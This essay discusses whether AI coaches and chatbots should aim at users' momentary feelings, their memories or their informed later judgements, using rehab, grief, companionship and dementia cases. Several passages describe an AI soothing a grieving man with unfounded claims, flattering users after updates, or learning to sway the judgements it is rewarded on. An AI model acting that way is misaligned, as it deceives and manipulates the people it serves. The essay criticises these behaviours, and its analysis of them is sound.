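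A coach that tried to maximise her comfort during each session would let her stop, but one that added up all her moments, including those in the following months, would tell her to continue. The first coach fails because it ignores those later months, so its failure gives no reason to prefer memory over experience.

An AI coach that tried to make a patient's memory of each knee exercise session as pleasant as possible would probably finish with gentle stretches, which is harmless and might help her come back the next day. But it could make the memory more pleasant still by leaving out the hardest bend, which may be the one that restores movement. Her memory of the session doesn't show how well her knee will work later.

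An informed judgement works well in this case. After three months, the coach could show her how far the knee now bends, what she reported during the exercises and what usually happens to people who skip them. It could then ask whether it had pushed her too hard or not hard enough. She might still reasonably decide that the last week of pain had brought too little benefit. Her answer would help the coach advise her next time, as well as other patients with similar priorities.

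### A conversation about grief

Suppose a man whose wife died in the spring wants to talk to a chatbot about her. The results from Heffner and colleagues suggest that he might feel better afterwards than if he wrote in a journal. In the conversations they studied, the chatbot's tone was nearly always more positive than the person's, and when the topic was painful, people's messages gradually moved towards the chatbot's tone.

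Whether that is a kindness depends on what he wants. He may not want to feel cheerful, because his sadness is a response to losing someone he loved. A system that maximised his mood would learn to steer him towards talking about his garden or his grandchildren. One that optimised for his memory of the conversation might let him cry and then close with something consoling. That seems better, but the most consoling thing to say could be that she felt no pain at the end, or that he did everything he could, and the chatbot may have no evidence for either.

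If he believed it, he would probably rate the conversation highly both that evening and a year later. This is a milder form of the problem with the false beliefs in Anthropic's data. To make an informed judgement, he would have to learn that the chatbot had no basis for what it wrote, and he might prefer not to find out. The rule against deceiving him has to come first here, however much the lie would raise any measure of his wellbeing.

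His judgment of the conversation may also depend on when he is asked. After a week he might resent having gone over the last days in the hospital, and after a year he might be glad of it, or the other way round. Neither date is obviously the right one. His wishes during the conversation are a better guide than a forecast of how he will eventually judge it. The chatbot can ask whether he wants comfort, practical help or to talk about her, and he can change his mind halfway through.

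### A companion chatbot

The third case is a woman who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night. Her mood improves a little each time, she remembers the conversations fondly, and she would be upset to lose them. The product is a success when judged by momentary feeling, memory or continued use. But the month-long trial suggests that she may be at least as lonely as before.

An observer who adds up her moments also has to know what the conversations replaced. They probably help if she would otherwise have spent two hours staring at the ceiling, but they may be a loss if she would otherwise have had dinner with a friend, even though every recorded conversation was pleasant. The chatbot's data can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show the dinners she missed.

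She would need that missing information to make an informed judgement. The company could offer her a simple record of how much time she had spent, how she felt before and after, and how often she reported seeing other people. It could then ask what she would like to change. She might still keep the two hours. If she is housebound and her friends have died, that may be a sensible decision, and a designer who overruled it for the sake of her wellbeing would be replacing her judgement with their own.

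But her judgement is less independent here than in the case of the knee. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot made people more interested in having an AI companion in future, so her attachment to the chatbot may influence the answer she gives while using it. She could also say at the start what she hopes to get from it, such as feeling able to go out more, and answer again after a week without it. If all three answers agree, there is good reason to trust them. If only the answer she gives during heavy use is favourable, the company should suspect that it is measuring attachment.

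### An aim and a way to check it

In all three cases, the person's informed judgement was the best standard available, and in two of them it had to be protected from the AI system. An AI system should therefore help people get what they would endorse if they knew how things felt and how they turned out. It should treat reports of feelings as evidence, give special weight to pain, and not try to raise either the experienced or the remembered score by deceiving people or changing their memories.

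The standard for checking a system can therefore differ from the reward for training it. Companies could train on many things, including honesty and the quality of the advice, and use people's delayed judgements to check whether the result was good. If those judgements became the reward, training would reward the system for influencing them. Simulated hindsight reduces that danger when the outcome is a fact outside the conversation, but not when it is the person's own opinion.

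Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would go further and train for the later outcomes. They want every provider to offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term wellbeing. They define wellbeing broadly, as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period, beyond making them feel better in the moment. Examples include less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

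That definition favors neither self. People feel regret when they look back, but their beliefs can be accurate whether or not they ever look back with satisfaction. The definition also leaves out too much of what the experiencing self feels. Someone in chronic pain who has a comfortable afternoon is better off for that afternoon, even if it changes nothing in the long run. Anderson and colleagues reply to a related worry, that momentary pleasure can be misleading, with examples such as smoking. Those examples show that a pleasure can lead to harm, which a full sum of moments would also count.

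One proposal is to send users optional follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, and to use the answers first for evaluation and then, if they prove valid, for training. Critics may object that such data are sparse, biased and private. Sparseness is a serious problem for training, because it is hard to tell from one answer a month later which of a hundred messages helped. It is a much smaller problem for evaluation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in regret from 23% to 20%, a company would need roughly 3,000 answers for each version of its chatbot, which is few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is harder to hear from people who were so disappointed that they left, so the company would have to follow up with a random sample of everyone who had used the chatbot, not just those who still do.

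Keeping the measures separate would help to catch another update that makes a system flatter its users. A company could report users' mood during conversations, their ratings afterwards and their judgements a month later, and hold back any version that improved one measure but clearly worsened another. Asking people several times also shows whether their judgements are stable. Someone might be pleased after a day, sorry after a month and pleased again after a year, and a single survey would miss those changes.

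Showing people both records corrects their judgement as well as measuring it. But someone has to make the records first, and a company that stores a person's moods could use them to sell things. A few voluntary questions before and after an important conversation would be enough for most purposes, and the person could keep the answers on their own device.

People could also set the balance themselves. A slider from "feel good now" to "be glad later" would be simple to build, but hard to use because hardly anyone would know what a setting of 60% meant. Anderson and colleagues offer a clearer choice between a concierge that does what the user asks, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them. When the coach objects to a plan, it has to give a brief reason based on the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it.

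Someone might pick the concierge every time and never hear anything unwelcome. Respecting their choice usually means accepting this, but the company still shouldn't let the concierge flatter or deceive them. The person who moves the slider or picks the role is also the one who plans and looks back, so the experiencing self has no separate say in the choice. A coach should therefore notice when someone who asked for toughness is in distress, and offer to stop.

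Some people can't judge an experience afterwards. A man with advanced dementia may enjoy an hour of old songs and conversation and have forgotten it by supper. His enjoyment won't show up in a later survey, and the hour may not advance any plans he has. A system that keeps him company should go by how he feels at the time.
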